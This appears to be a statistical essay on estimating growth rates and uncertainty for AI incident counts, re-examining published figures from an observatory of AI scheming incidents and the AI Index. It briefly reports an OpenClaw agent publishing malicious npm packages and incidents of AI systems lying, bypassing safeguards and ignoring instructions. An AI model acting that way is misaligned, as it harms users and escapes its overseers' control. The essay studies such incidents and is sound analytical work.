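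Abraham and colleagues adjusted counts of deepfake incidents for media attention and the availability of tools. The adjusted series moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, although the unadjusted counts stayed near zero until 2023. The adjusted pattern looks more like a lasting shock than an outbreak. However, their method divides a series into periods with constant averages, so it would also turn gradual growth through copying into steps.

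Such shocks can also affect counts of all AI incidents together. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) compares entries in the OECD's monitor before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Entries rose from an average of 12.0 a month over the 107 months before the release to 95.9 a month over the 23 months after it, an eightfold increase, although the paper reports it as 4.6-fold. These averages don't show whether the count jumped at the release or climbed gradually, and they don't separate harm from news coverage, which also increased.

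### Fraud and attacks that spread

Fraud is the most plausible case of incidents causing further incidents on a large scale, because criminals can copy what worked for others. Atherton notes that scammers can reuse the same template in different countries, each time featuring people whom local victims trust. In Albania, a fake video showed an emergency doctor promoting a "miracle" cream, and in Bulgaria similar adverts used well-known local figures to sell joint-pain products. The two Florida scams with fake pictures of missing dogs happened twelve weeks apart.

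But three mechanisms could produce the same list of entries. One gang may have run several of these scams, which would make them a cluster. Separate gangs may have copied one another, which would count as triggering. Or they may all have bought the same software, which would be a shared shock. Atherton's list includes a platform that scam networks with $75 million in proceeds reportedly used.

Telling these explanations apart would require evidence about the perpetrators and their tools, which news reports often lack. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. The epidemic analogy may therefore hold for part of AI fraud, but nobody knows whether n is nearer 0.1 or 0.8. The standard error would be 1.1 times the Poisson value if n were 0.1 and five times if n were 0.8.

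The analogy fits best where an attack gives the attacker the means for the next one. Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw reportedly stole login credentials, which can give access to more accounts. In another case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an OpenClaw agent published malicious packages to npm, a public registry where programmers download code. Anyone who installed them could have become the next victim. If each such attack led to more than one further attack, the noise would be fully demographic, as in an epidemic, and the first few cases could determine the whole curve. By Atherton's count, only five of the 109 entries added between February and April 2026 were about cybersecurity and malicious use, far too few to estimate n.

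## Which methods give intervals of the right width?

The 300 invented incidents grew at a rate of 0.69 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.90 if the incidents were independent and 0.08 to 1.31 if lasting shocks had moved the monthly counts. An analyst with a real series doesn't know which kind of noise produced it. Several methods widen the interval to allow for this. The simplest need only the counts, while the most demanding also need assumptions about how incidents arise.

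### Scaling the standard error

Quasi-Poisson regression starts with an ordinary Poisson fit, measures the dispersion ratio from the gaps between the counts and the fitted curve, and multiplies the standard error by the square root of that ratio. The estimated growth rate does not change, as *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* (2026) explains. For the erratic weekly counts 3, 10, 2, 16, 9 and 25, the ratio is 3.4, so the standard error rises from 0.080 to 0.148 and the interval widens from 0.18–0.50 a week to 0.05–0.63.

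That interval is still too narrow, because six counts give only a rough estimate of the ratio. The estimate's relative error is about √(2/(number of periods − 2)), or 71% for six periods and 45% for twelve. Treating an estimated dispersion as exact makes intervals too narrow, a problem that *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) describes for gene data. The usual correction is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution, 2.78 for six periods or 2.23 for twelve. The interval for the erratic counts then runs from −0.07 to 0.75, so it no longer excludes zero growth.

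The analyst should treat any ratio below 1 as 1, unless there is a reason for incidents to occur at regular intervals. For the smooth counts 4, 6, 7, 11, 15 and 22, the ratio was 0.03, and scaling by its square root would shrink the standard error to 0.014.

Quasi-Poisson regression allows for clusters and shocks that begin and end within one counting period. It misses most of the effect of a cluster that spans many periods, such as ten incidents spread over 30 days and counted daily. A high ratio can also mean that the fitted curve has the wrong shape. If growth slowed halfway through the series, an exponential curve would fit badly, and widening the interval around its slope would not fix the poor fit.

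The adjustment can be small for real AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.85 for monthly deepfake incidents, after accounting for media attention and the availability of tools, and 1.2 for incidents with autonomous vehicles. Those ratios widen the intervals by 36% and 10%, respectively.

### Letting the scatter grow with the count

Quasi-Poisson regression assumes that the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean. In negative binomial regression it grows faster, as *Neuroimaging Meta Regression for Coordinate Based Meta Analysis Data* (2023) notes. With an expected count μ, the variance is

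μ + α · μ²

and the computer estimates α together with the growth rate. This formula suits shocks that move every count by a similar percentage. Shocks of 40% correspond to an α of 0.4², or 0.16.

The formula also changes how much each month influences the slope. In a quasi-Poisson fit, a month with 120 expected incidents has ten times the weight of a month with 12. In a negative binomial fit with an α of 0.16, it has only 1.4 times the weight, because a shock disturbs both months by the same proportion.

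Neither the quasi-likelihood nor the negative binomial formula is always better. *Bayesian inference for generalized linear models via quasi-posteriors* (2023) compared them on simulated counts with more scatter than a Poisson model predicts. Plain Poisson intervals tended to exclude the true value. The quasi-likelihood intervals had about the right coverage and were narrower than the negative binomial ones, but the simulated counts did not follow the negative binomial formula.

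Ma suggests a negative binomial distribution as a simple way to compensate for leaving chance in transmission out of the model. This can work only if that chance leaves visible scatter around the curve. *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number* compares intervals on simulated epidemics. When the noise was negative binomial, nominal 95% intervals from a Poisson fit to fifteen weeks contained the true value 45% of the time. Intervals from a straight line fitted to the logarithms, whose width depends on the measured scatter, contained it 90% of the time. But when the simulated data had no noise, the straight-line intervals contained the true value only 25% of the time, because the estimate was wrong and there was little scatter to widen the interval.

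The value of α also has to suit the purpose. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that an α of 0.5 made the data most probable. They used 1.5 instead, because lower values left too little variation for their next step, a search for sudden changes. This made their standard errors about 1.4 times too large.

### Neighbouring months that move together

Both regressions treat the months as independent. Newey–West standard errors drop this assumption. Each month's pull on the slope is its gap from the curve multiplied by its distance from the average time. If the months are independent, the sum of the squared pulls determines the standard error. The Newey–West formula adds to this sum the products of neighbouring months' pulls, with less weight for months further apart. When neighbouring counts lie on the same side of the curve, most of these products are positive and the standard error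 grows.

The formula needs a long series. For the six erratic counts, the squared pulls alone give a standard error of 0.10. Including adjacent weeks reduces it to 0.06, below the Poisson value of 0.08, because the counts happen to zigzag.

Block resampling uses the same information in a different way:

1. Fit the curve and divide each gap by the square root of the fitted count, so that gaps from small and large months are comparable.
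2. Cut the gaps into blocks of, say, three consecutive months.
3. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until they fill the whole period. Rescale the gaps and add them to the fitted curve.
4. Refit the growth rate, repeat a few thousand times, and use the spread of the results as the interval.

Each block keeps successive months together, so it preserves some of the correlation caused by shocks that last a few months. Longer blocks preserve more of it, but fewer of them fit into the series. If deviations in successive months have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the slope in a long series is 3 times what it would be for independent months. Blocks of three months give a factor of 1.8, blocks of six months 2.3, and blocks of twelve months 2.7. Two years of data contain eight separate three-month blocks, four six-month blocks, or two twelve-month blocks.

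Using blocks of one period amounts to shuffling, which gave poor coverage when Mattamira and Prosper Feldman tried it on simulated epidemics. Blocks of any length also miss early random variation that has changed the slope of the whole curve, because the fitted slope already includes its effect.

### Simulating a series for every candidate rate

The method that Taylor and colleagues used for Ebola also works for incidents. The analyst simulates incidents at a chosen growth rate, with assumed cluster sizes, triggering and shocks. The interval consists of all growth rates for which the observed slope lies in the middle 95% of simulated slopes.

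This method doesn't rely on approximations for long series, so it can handle empty months and lopsided errors. The analyst can also treat the simulated incidents exactly like the real ones. For example, if the real series starts in the month when counts began to rise, the program can start each simulated series by the same rule. The interval then accounts for the bias from choosing the start this way.

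But the width depends on the noise the analyst programs into the model, as the different intervals for the counts from 4 to 22 showed. Taylor and colleagues describe finding an appropriate model structure as "a key but separate issue".

The data can sometimes rule out a model structure. One check, which King and colleagues used for Ebola, is to compare the correlation between successive weekly counts in simulated and real data. A clear mismatch means the model is wrong, but a match in a short series is weak evidence that it is right.

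### Growth rates that wander

All the methods so far assume one growth rate for the whole period. In a state-space model, the growth rate itself changes a little every month:

growth rate this month = growth rate last month + random change

log of expected count this month = log of expected count last month + growth rate this month

The random changes have a standard deviation σ. Goldstein and colleagues used the same idea for the reproduction number, whose logarithm took a random step each week. The analyst supplies the counts and a prior, which is a range of values for σ considered plausible before seeing the data. The computer then searches for all the growth-rate paths that fit the counts reasonably well.

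This allows for lasting shocks and gradual changes, and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. But the forecasts depend heavily on σ. Even if the current level and growth rate were known exactly, a 95% forecast interval for the expected count a year later would extend by a factor of 2.7 in either direction if σ were 0.02 a month, and by a factor of 12 if σ were 0.05.

A year of sparse counts is too little data to determine which value of σ is right. With σ at 0.05, the expected counts typically differ from the best-fitting exponential curve by only about 10% over twelve months, while independent counts of about 12 a month vary by 29% through chance alone. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the prior.

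*Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (Goldwasser, 2026) penalises rough curves instead of using a prior, but someone still has to choose how strong the penalty should be. The method gave results similar to those of leading methods with a fraction of the computation. The tests used COVID-19 and influenza data, which contain far more cases than any AI incident database.

In a related model, the rate switches between a few fixed levels instead of wandering. Abraham and colleagues fitted one with six levels to autonomous-vehicle incidents, because their framework has six phases. The monthly counts took only five values, from 0 to 4, and each fitted level collapsed onto a single whole number.

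### Self-exciting models

The Hawkes model, in which incidents trigger further incidents, is the most demanding option. It needs the date of every incident, a formula for the background rate, and usually a formula for the delay between an incident and those it triggers. Fitting the model means finding the background rate, branching ratio n and typical delay that make the observed dates most probable.

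If the background formula is wrong, the estimate of n will be wrong too. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) tested this with artificial series of independent events, whose rate changed over time as it does in real financial data. The true n was zero, but the fitted values were around 1. Triggering multiplies the standard error by 1/(1 − n), which becomes infinite at n = 1.

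*Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) simulated series with a true n of 0.5 and spontaneous events that came in bunches. Models that assumed independent spontaneous events typically gave an n of 0.67 or 0.81, depending on the formula for the delays. With those values of n, the standard error would grow by a factor of 3 or 5 instead of 2.

Estimating the delays without assuming a formula typically takes about 100,000 events, according to *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025). But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports only 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Incidents triggered by others from before the record began also look spontaneous, which causes a further error.

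Hardiman and Bouchaud avoid the delay formula by calculating n from the mean and variance of counts in long windows. But even in their simulated series of about 100,000 events, the estimate was slightly too low. Herrera-Marín proves a more general limit. An interval for n that remains valid when some triggering is very slow cannot shrink as quickly as one that assumes fast triggering, even when the triggering is actually fast.

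### Filling in late entries

A count by event date is incomplete for the newest months, and none of these methods corrects that. Nowcasting estimates how many incidents are missing. It uses a reporting triangle, a table that sorts incidents by when they happened and how long they took to enter the database. The bottom right of the table is empty because, as *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* explains, nobody can yet observe delays longer than the time since the incidents happened.

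This invented triangle shows what an analyst would have at the end of April if every entry arrived within two months:

| Month of event | Entered the same month | One month later | Two months later | Entered so far | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 14 | 10 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| March | 16 | 8 | – | 24 | 30 |
| April | 18 | – | – | 18 | 36 |

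Of the incidents that happened from January to March, editors entered 40 in the month they happened, and a month later the total was 64, an increase by a factor of 1.6. In the second month of waiting, the total for January and February rose from 40 to 50, a factor of 1.25. The estimated final count is therefore 24 × 1.25 = 30 for March and 18 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 36 for April. A line through the logarithms of the incomplete counts has a slope of −0.05 a month, compared with 0.18 for the estimated final counts.

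April's estimate of 36 is based on 18 incidents, so its relative error is at least 24%, compared with 17% for a complete count of 36. Fitting a curve to the estimates as if they were real counts gives an interval that is too narrow. It is better to fit the 18 and specify in the regression that it represents half of the final count.

In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure the remaining uncertainty by repeating the calculation for past dates and comparing the estimates with the data that arrived later. By default, they use a history three times as long as the longest delay. Twenty of the entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 were for incidents 9 to 19 months old. Covering a 19-month delay with the default ratio would require almost five years of history, and the editors' habits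 would have to stay stable throughout.

Applying reporting delays measured for one kind of event to another is risky. When Johnson and colleagues applied delays from all German COVID-19 patients to children under five, whose delays were shorter, the forecast error score more than doubled. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found that delays in a database of armed conflicts vary with an event's location and number of deaths.

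Delays also vary between types of AI incident. Abraham and colleagues measured an average delay of 17 days for deepfakes since 2021 and 170 days for autonomous vehicles. They then multiplied the newest month's deepfake count by up to five, so one extra entry can add five incidents to the estimate. They probably measured delays from the event to the news report, not to the database entry. By their figures, 97.7% of recent deepfake incidents had delays within four months, but many of the database entries from May to July 2026 took longer.

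Nowcasting cannot recover incidents that never reach the database. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database recorded at most four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two series.

### What a dozen counts cannot determine

Twelve monthly counts can give a rough estimate of the level and the growth rate. They contain little information about anything else:

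- **Dispersion ratio:** if the true ratio is 1, the measured one will lie anywhere between 0.3 and 2.0 in 95% of series.
- **Correlation between months:** its standard error is about 0.28. A measured value of 0.25 is compatible with −0.3 and with 0.8, and in a long series a correlation of 0.8 would triple the standard error of the growth rate.
- **Branching ratio and size of the largest clusters:** both depend on rare events or slow delays, which may not have occurred yet.
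- **Change in the growth rate (σ):** sparse counts hide it almost completely.
- **Change in the reporting rate:** a steady change looks exactly like growth, however many counts there are.

A richer model fitted to these counts still produces a value for each parameter, but that value mostly reflects the prior or the chosen formula. One check is to refit the model with a different prior. If the interval for n moves with the prior, the data have contributed little to it. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman describe another check, which is to generate many artificial series from the fitted model and refit the model to each one. If the estimates of a parameter vary widely, a real series of that length cannot determine it.

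Forecasts can also vary with the choice of model. Abraham and colleagues applied three forecasting models to the same deepfake counts, and the lowest forecast was 47% below the highest. For autonomous vehicles, one of their models forecast 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes negative values, which are impossible, because the model assumes normally distributed errors.

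### How many incidents are enough?

In a long exponential series, the standard error of the growth rate is r · √(φ/N), where N is the number of incidents and φ is the long-run dispersion ratio. For a 95% interval that reaches no further than a fraction m of r to either side, the analyst needs

N = φ · (1.96/m)²

| Dispersion ratio φ | Incidents needed for ±50% | For ±20% | For ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
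| 1 (independent) | 15 | 96 | 384 |
| 1.8 | 28 | 173 | 691 |
| 4 | 61 | 384 | 1,537 |

These numbers are minimums. They assume the expected count has grown about 150-fold and the analyst knows φ. For shorter series, the analyst has to divide N by r² · V, where V is the count-weighted variance of time. If incidents double every year for two years, r² · V is 0.145. An interval of ±20% then requires about 660 independent incidents instead of 96, or about 2,600 if φ is 4.

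### Testing an interval on held-out periods

An analyst can test a method by fitting it to all but the most recent periods, then forecasting the counts in those periods. If the method works, about 95% of the actual counts should fall inside its 95% forecast intervals. These intervals must account for the scatter of the new counts as well as the uncertainty in the fitted curve.

Forecasts one month ahead provide many tests but little information about the growth rate. If the estimated rate is too high by 0.3 a year, next month's forecast is only 2.5% too high, well within the random scatter of about 21% expected with 22 incidents a month. A year ahead, the same error makes the forecast 35% too high, which is easier to notice, but a young database allows very few such tests.

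If a method's intervals have the intended 95% coverage, three test years will all fall inside them 86% of the time. The same result occurs 51% of the time with 80% coverage and 12.5% of the time with 50% coverage. To rule out coverage below 90% at the usual confidence level, an analyst would need 29 test years in a row to fall inside their intervals. That number assumes the tests are independent, but one lasting shock can cause misses in several years.

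Johnson and colleagues had far more material, with estimates made on each of 159 days. They compared each estimate with the data available 40 days later, so that all the final counts were equally complete. Their 95% intervals contained 96% of the later values. AI incident research has no comparable record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that other safety-critical fields already forecast incidents routinely, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

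### Reporting a growth rate from few incidents

1. Count incidents by event date and merge duplicates. The OECD's monitor groups news in four-day windows, so later articles about the same event can create new entries.
2. Choose the start and end dates before looking at the trend, or show the results for several start dates.
3. Leave out the incomplete months, or tell the regression what share of their incidents has been entered.
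4. Fit a Poisson regression to the monthly counts. King and colleagues advise never fitting running totals.
5. Multiply the standard error by the square root of the dispersion ratio, using 1 if the ratio is lower, and take the multiplier from the t distribution.
6. Calculate a second interval that allows for lasting shocks or triggering, and say where the assumed values come from.
7. State the number of incidents, the number of months, and how much of the growth better reporting could explain.

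If the 300 invented incidents over 24 months had a measured dispersion ratio of 2, the report could read: "Recorded incidents grew at a rate of 0.69 a year. The 95% interval is 0.39 to 1.00 if months are independent, and 0.16 to 1.23 if deviations in successive months have a correlation of 0.5. If the reporting rate grew at a rate of 0.2 a year, the wider interval is compatible with no growth in incidents."

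## How much confidence do published growth figures for AI incidents deserve?

Three published figures can be tested with these methods. The Loss of Control Observatory's prototype found incidents growing by 47% a month, the AI Index reported 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, and a January 2026 forecast predicts 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. The counts, growth estimates and p-values below come from the sources, as does the forecast's range. The other intervals and the extrapolations are new calculations from the sources' numbers.

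### An interval for 47% a month

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their data and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether chance could explain it, they compared every day of the first period with every day of the last, 1,024 pairs in all. The later day had more incidents in 1,017 of them, counting each tie as half.

They also fitted a Poisson regression to all 152 days. It gave a growth rate of 0.013 a day, or about 47% more incidents each month, with a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴². The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if there were no underlying growth and the model were otherwise correct. The paper gives no interval for the 47%, but one can work it out from the p-value:

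1. The natural logarithm of 1.47 is 0.385, so the growth rate is 0.385 a month.
2. In a normal distribution, a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² belongs to an estimate 13.7 standard errors away from zero.
3. The standard error is therefore 0.385/13.7 = 0.028 a month.
4. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 0.330 to 0.440, or growth of 39% to 55% a month.

The formula for independent events, 1/√(N·V), gives the same standard error. With N = 698 incidents and a variance V of about 1,600 square days in their dates, the result is 0.00094 a day, or 0.028 a month. The tiny p-value therefore depends on treating all 698 incidents as independent.

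Scaling the standard error for the measured dispersion ratio of 1.80 widens the interval only slightly, to 37–58% a month. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues also refitted the data with a negative binomial regression and got a p-value of 0.006, which corresponds to an estimate 2.75 standard errors from zero instead of 13.7.

The paper does not make clear which regression was refitted. It could be the one above, or a second one that also included the daily number of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI. The second gave a growth rate of 0.008 a day, or 27% a month. The table covers both possibilities, assuming that the refit left the estimated growth rate unchanged.

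| Regression | Published p-value | Growth per month | Standard error of the monthly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² | 47% | 0.028 | 39% to 55% |
| Poisson, scaled for a dispersion ratio of 1.80 | – | 47% | 0.038 | 37% to 58% |
| Negative binomial, if without post numbers | 0.006 | 47% | 0.140 | 12% to 93% |
| Poisson with post numbers | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 27% | 0.039 | 18% to 37% |
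| Negative binomial, if with post numbers | 0.006 | 27% | 0.087 | 7% to 51% |

The refit probably included the post numbers. The standard error would otherwise have grown fivefold, which would take a dispersion ratio of about 25, but including them gives growth by a factor of 2.2. A software default could explain that factor. In statsmodels, a widely used Python library, one standard way to run a negative binomial regression sets the scatter parameter α to 1 unless the analyst changes it. For these daily counts, this makes the standard error 2.2 times the Poisson one. An α of about 0.17 would match the measured scatter.

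If this guess is right, the refit widened the interval more than the daily scatter required. All five intervals still exclude zero, so reported incidents almost certainly rose during those five months. Their growth rate is much less certain than a reader might infer from a p-value with 41 zeros after the decimal point.

### Incidents compared with posts

People also posted more about AI during those months, but posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold (1.39-fold in the paper's appendix). The share of screened posts that led to an incident therefore rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

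Counting noise does not threaten this comparison. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio between two independent counts is the square root of the sum of their reciprocals:

√(1/65 + 1/319) = 0.136

The interval for the 4.9-fold increase therefore runs from 3.8 to 6.4, and widens to 3.4–7.0 with a dispersion ratio of 1.80. Even the lowest value, 3.4, is twice the increase in screened posts.

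Errors by the language model that scored the posts could have made growth look smaller than it was. Suppose the model wrongly gave one screened post in 1,000 a score of 5 or more. Then 31 of the incidents counted in the first period and 53 of those in the last would be false, and the remaining incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, almost eightfold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of human experts on 52 posts, far too few to detect such a rare error.

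The 27% a month that remains after allowing for the number of posts still includes any change in how people document incidents.

### One growth rate for five months

The regression also assumes that incidents grew at the same rate throughout. Subtracting the first and last periods from the total leaves 314 incidents in the 88 days between them. The fitted curve can be compared with all three counts:

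| Period | Days | Incidents found | Incidents expected from the fitted curve | Found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 59 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 88 | 314 | 365 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 274 | 10.0 |

The fitted curve is too high in the middle and too low at the end. Even with a dispersion ratio of 1.80, chance would produce such a poor fit less than 1% of the time. The daily average grew by about 33% a month from the first period to the second and by about 67% a month from the second to the third, so the 47% figure lies between the rates of a slower and a faster phase.

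A jump in early 2026 explains this pattern at least as well as steady growth does. If the agent models released in February caused the jump, the interval of 39% to 55% is a range for the slope of a line drawn across that jump, and it gives no reason to expect the same growth in later months.

### The counts after March

A simple extrapolation starts from the 319 incidents of the last 32 days. The middle of June is 111 days, or 3.7 months, after the middle of that period, and 1.47 to the power of 3.7 is 4.16. Adjusting for the 30 days of June gives

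319 × (30/32) × 4.16 = 1,240 incidents

For July, the same calculation gives 1,900. (The fitted curve itself runs below the last period's counts, so it gives somewhat less, about 1,070 and 1,630.)

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's findings of 28 August, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The table compares these counts with extrapolations at lower rates:

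| Growth per month after the last period | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, the estimate | 1,240 | 1,900 |
| 39%, lower end of the Poisson interval | 1,010 | 1,470 |
| 37%, lower end with a dispersion ratio of 1.80 | 950 | 1,340 |
| 12%, lower end of the widest interval | 450 | 520 |
| No growth | 299 | 309 |
| **Reported by the Observatory** | **158** | **306** |

The July count is almost exactly what we would expect if there had been no growth since February and March, and the June count is about half of that. Even the widest interval in the earlier table would have failed as a forecast.

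No change of method is needed to explain the gap, although one could. According to Sina, the record that The News International reported was for the 30 days up to 7 August, which had 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March, so July, with 9.9 a day, was not a record month. The March peak is close to the prototype's average of 10.0 a day up to 12 March, so the Observatory does not seem to have revised those counts much.

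The definition of an incident also appears unchanged. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) and the prototype's paper both describe an incident as a case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. A change in the search terms could still matter. The prototype searched for a list of AI terms that included many product names, such as Clawdbot and Moltbot, two earlier names of OpenClaw. If the Observatory stopped adding new products to that list, it would miss some later posts. The effect would probably be limited, since the list also included general terms such as "AI" and "chatbot".

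The Observatory's running total, 1,664 incidents by 9 August, provides another check. News reports differ on when this total begins. If it includes the prototype's 698 incidents, 966 came in the 150 days after 12 March. If it begins in January 2026, it includes at least the 319 from the prototype's last period, which leaves at most 1,345. The average after 12 March was therefore between 6.4 and 9.0 a day, lower than in the prototype's last period. The fitted curve implies about 4,800 incidents in those 150 days, 3.5 to 5 times the number identified.

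### A narrow interval and a trend that ended

The interval of 39% to 55% is for the average growth rate between October and March. It would be wrong if the true rate for those months had been, say, 30%. The June count depends on what happened after March, which the interval doesn't cover, so a failed extrapolation to June does not by itself prove that the interval was wrong.

The growth rate must have changed, because one constant rate does not fit both the rise and the June count. The daily average fell from 10.0 in the prototype's last period to 5.3 in June, a decline of about 16% a month. On the logarithmic scale, that is four standard errors below the estimate of 47%, even with the largest standard error in the table.

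The interval was also too narrow for most readers, who usually want to know how fast incidents are growing over a longer period than the past five months. If product launches can triple the count within weeks, and interest or posting can then fade, the interval for the long-term growth rate has to allow for such swings. A rough way to measure them is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of five daily averages: the prototype's three periods, June and July. The slope corresponds to growth of 15% a month, with a 95% interval from −8% to 44%. Doubling the length of the series made the interval several times wider because the later months added variation that could not be seen in the first five.

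The same caution applies to the rise from June to July, which the OECD monitor's summary and most news reports used. Incidents rose from 158 to 306, an increase of 94%. With a dispersion ratio of 1.80, the 95% interval for that increase runs from 50% to 151%, so day-to-day chance does not explain it. But June was a low month. From the prototype's last period to the 30 days up to 7 August, the daily average rose from 10.0 to 11.3, or 2.5% a month, with an interval from −2% to 7%. An analyst could truthfully report that incidents had almost doubled in a month or that they had barely increased since early March.

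Claims about the most serious incidents rest on far fewer cases. Eastern Eye reports that a growing proportion of incidents fell into the higher-severity classes. In the prototype's data, only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or more out of 9. If the number of these incidents grew by 47% a month and they were independent, the interval for the monthly growth rate would run from 12% to 92%. Only a large shift in the proportion of serious incidents would stand out against that much noise.

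### The AI Index's rise of 55%

The AI Index gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, based on the AI Incident Database. The ratio is 1.55. Its interval follows from the same formula as for the Observatory's two periods:

1. The logarithm of 362/233 is 0.441.
2. The standard error is √(1/233 + 1/362) = 0.084.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 0.276 to 0.605.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives growth of 32% to 83%.

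The interval is wider if incidents come in clusters or trigger others:

| Dispersion ratio | Standard error | 95% interval for growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.084 | 32% to 83% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 23% to 96% |
| 4 | 0.168 | 12% to 116% |

An analyst can't estimate the dispersion ratio from two annual totals, so it has to come from another source. The monthly ratios that Abraham and colleagues measured were below 2, but annual ratios could be higher because a year includes more of each slow cluster than a month does. Even with a ratio of 4, the interval excludes zero growth in recorded incidents.

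These intervals don't include the uncertainty from late entries. Adding the 41 known late entries for 2025 to that year alone would raise the growth from 55% to 73%. But the AI Index had already published the 2024 total of 233 in its 2025 edition, so both totals seem to date from the spring after the year they cover, when editors had spent about the same time adding late entries. This makes them more comparable than two totals taken from the database on the same day. If both totals were missing the same share of entries, the growth remains 55%.

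Changes in the reporting rate matter more. If editors found a 20% larger share of incidents in 2025 than in 2024, incidents grew by 29% instead of 55%. If incidents are independent, the interval around that 29% would be 10% to 53%. With a dispersion ratio of 4, the interval would include zero.

### Is the growth speeding up?

The AI Index count grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, so the growth rate barely changed. The 2024 figure implies a total of about 149 incidents for 2023. The count rose by 129 incidents in 2025, compared with 84 in 2024, but yearly increases get larger in any series that grows by a constant percentage.

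Comparing two growth rates is harder than measuring one. The total for 2024 enters both, once as the end of the first year's growth and once as the start of the second's. If it is too high by chance, growth looks too fast in the first year and too slow in the second. Its variance therefore counts four times:

standard error of the change = √(1/149 + 4/233 + 1/362) = 0.163

That is almost twice the standard error of the growth rate for 2025. The measured change is −0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.31. If incidents were independent, any total for 2025 between about 263 and 499, or growth of 13% to 114%, would have been compatible with no change in the growth rate from the year before. With a dispersion ratio of 4, the total would have needed to reach about 680 to show acceleration.

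The similarity of 56% and 55% is partly luck. Independent incidents would give two growth rates this close only about 3% of the time, even if the underlying growth rate had not changed. Three annual totals are too few to show that the process is unusually regular. Editors whose capacity grows steadily could also produce such a smooth series.

### A forecast of 6 to 11 times as many

The January 2026 forecast also uses the AI Incident Database. The forecasters fitted a Poisson regression to annual totals from the 1990s to 2025, allowing the growth rate to change once, around 2021. They gave recent years extra weight and scaled up the incomplete 2025 total using the usual monthly pattern of reporting. A second model divided the total among types of risk. They then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions, and the middle 90% of the results ranged from 6 to 11 times as many incidents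 a year by 2030.

A sixfold increase over five years means growth of 43% a year, and an elevenfold increase means 62%. Starting from the AI Index's count of 362, recorded incidents would reach between about 2,200 and 4,000 a year.

Two of the modelling choices tend to make a Poisson interval too narrow. First, the forecasters chose the start of the growth period, around 2021, by looking at when counts began to rise noticeably. Second, giving a year double weight in a regression counts its incidents twice, which makes the standard error too small unless the analyst corrects it.

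The forecasters tested their method on past data by fitting the model to earlier years, predicting the totals for 2022 to 2024, and comparing the results with a baseline that extended the recent average forward. The model was much closer than the baseline in 2024, when incidents surged, but it was not closer in every year. This is modest support for the method, because a flat baseline is easy to improve on when counts are growing.

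The test provides little evidence about whether the range is wide enough. The forecasters used the errors from those same three years to set the width of their ranges, so the years are not an independent check. Even an independent check would have been weak with only three years. The test also covered predictions no more than three years ahead, whereas the forecast covers five.

### Comparing the ranges

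Compounding 2025's growth over five years gives an alternative to the forecast's range. The lower end of the 95% interval for that growth gives 1.32⁵ = 4.0, and the upper end gives 1.83⁵, or about 21. The forecast uses a 90% range, which is narrower than a 95% range by definition, so the table also gives the other calculations at 90%.

| Method | Dispersion ratio | 90% range for 2030, as a multiple of 2025 |
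|---|---|---|
| Forecast of January 2026 | set from past errors | 6 to 11 |
| Growth from 2024 to 2025, compounded | 1 | 4.5 to 18 |
| Growth from 2024 to 2025, compounded | 4 | 2.3 to 36 |
| Poisson regression on 2023 to 2025 | 1 | 6.2 to 13.5 |
| Poisson regression on 2023 to 2025 | 4 | 4.2 to 20 |

The forecast's range of 6 to 11 is narrower than the 4.5 to 18 from comparing two years, but this does not prove that the forecast is overconfident, because a model fitted to many years has more counts from which to estimate the slope. A plain Poisson regression on just three annual totals (fourth row) already gives 6.2 to 13.5, close to the forecast's range. The forecast's range is therefore about as wide as one would get by assuming that incidents are independent and that the recent growth rate continues unchanged until 2030.

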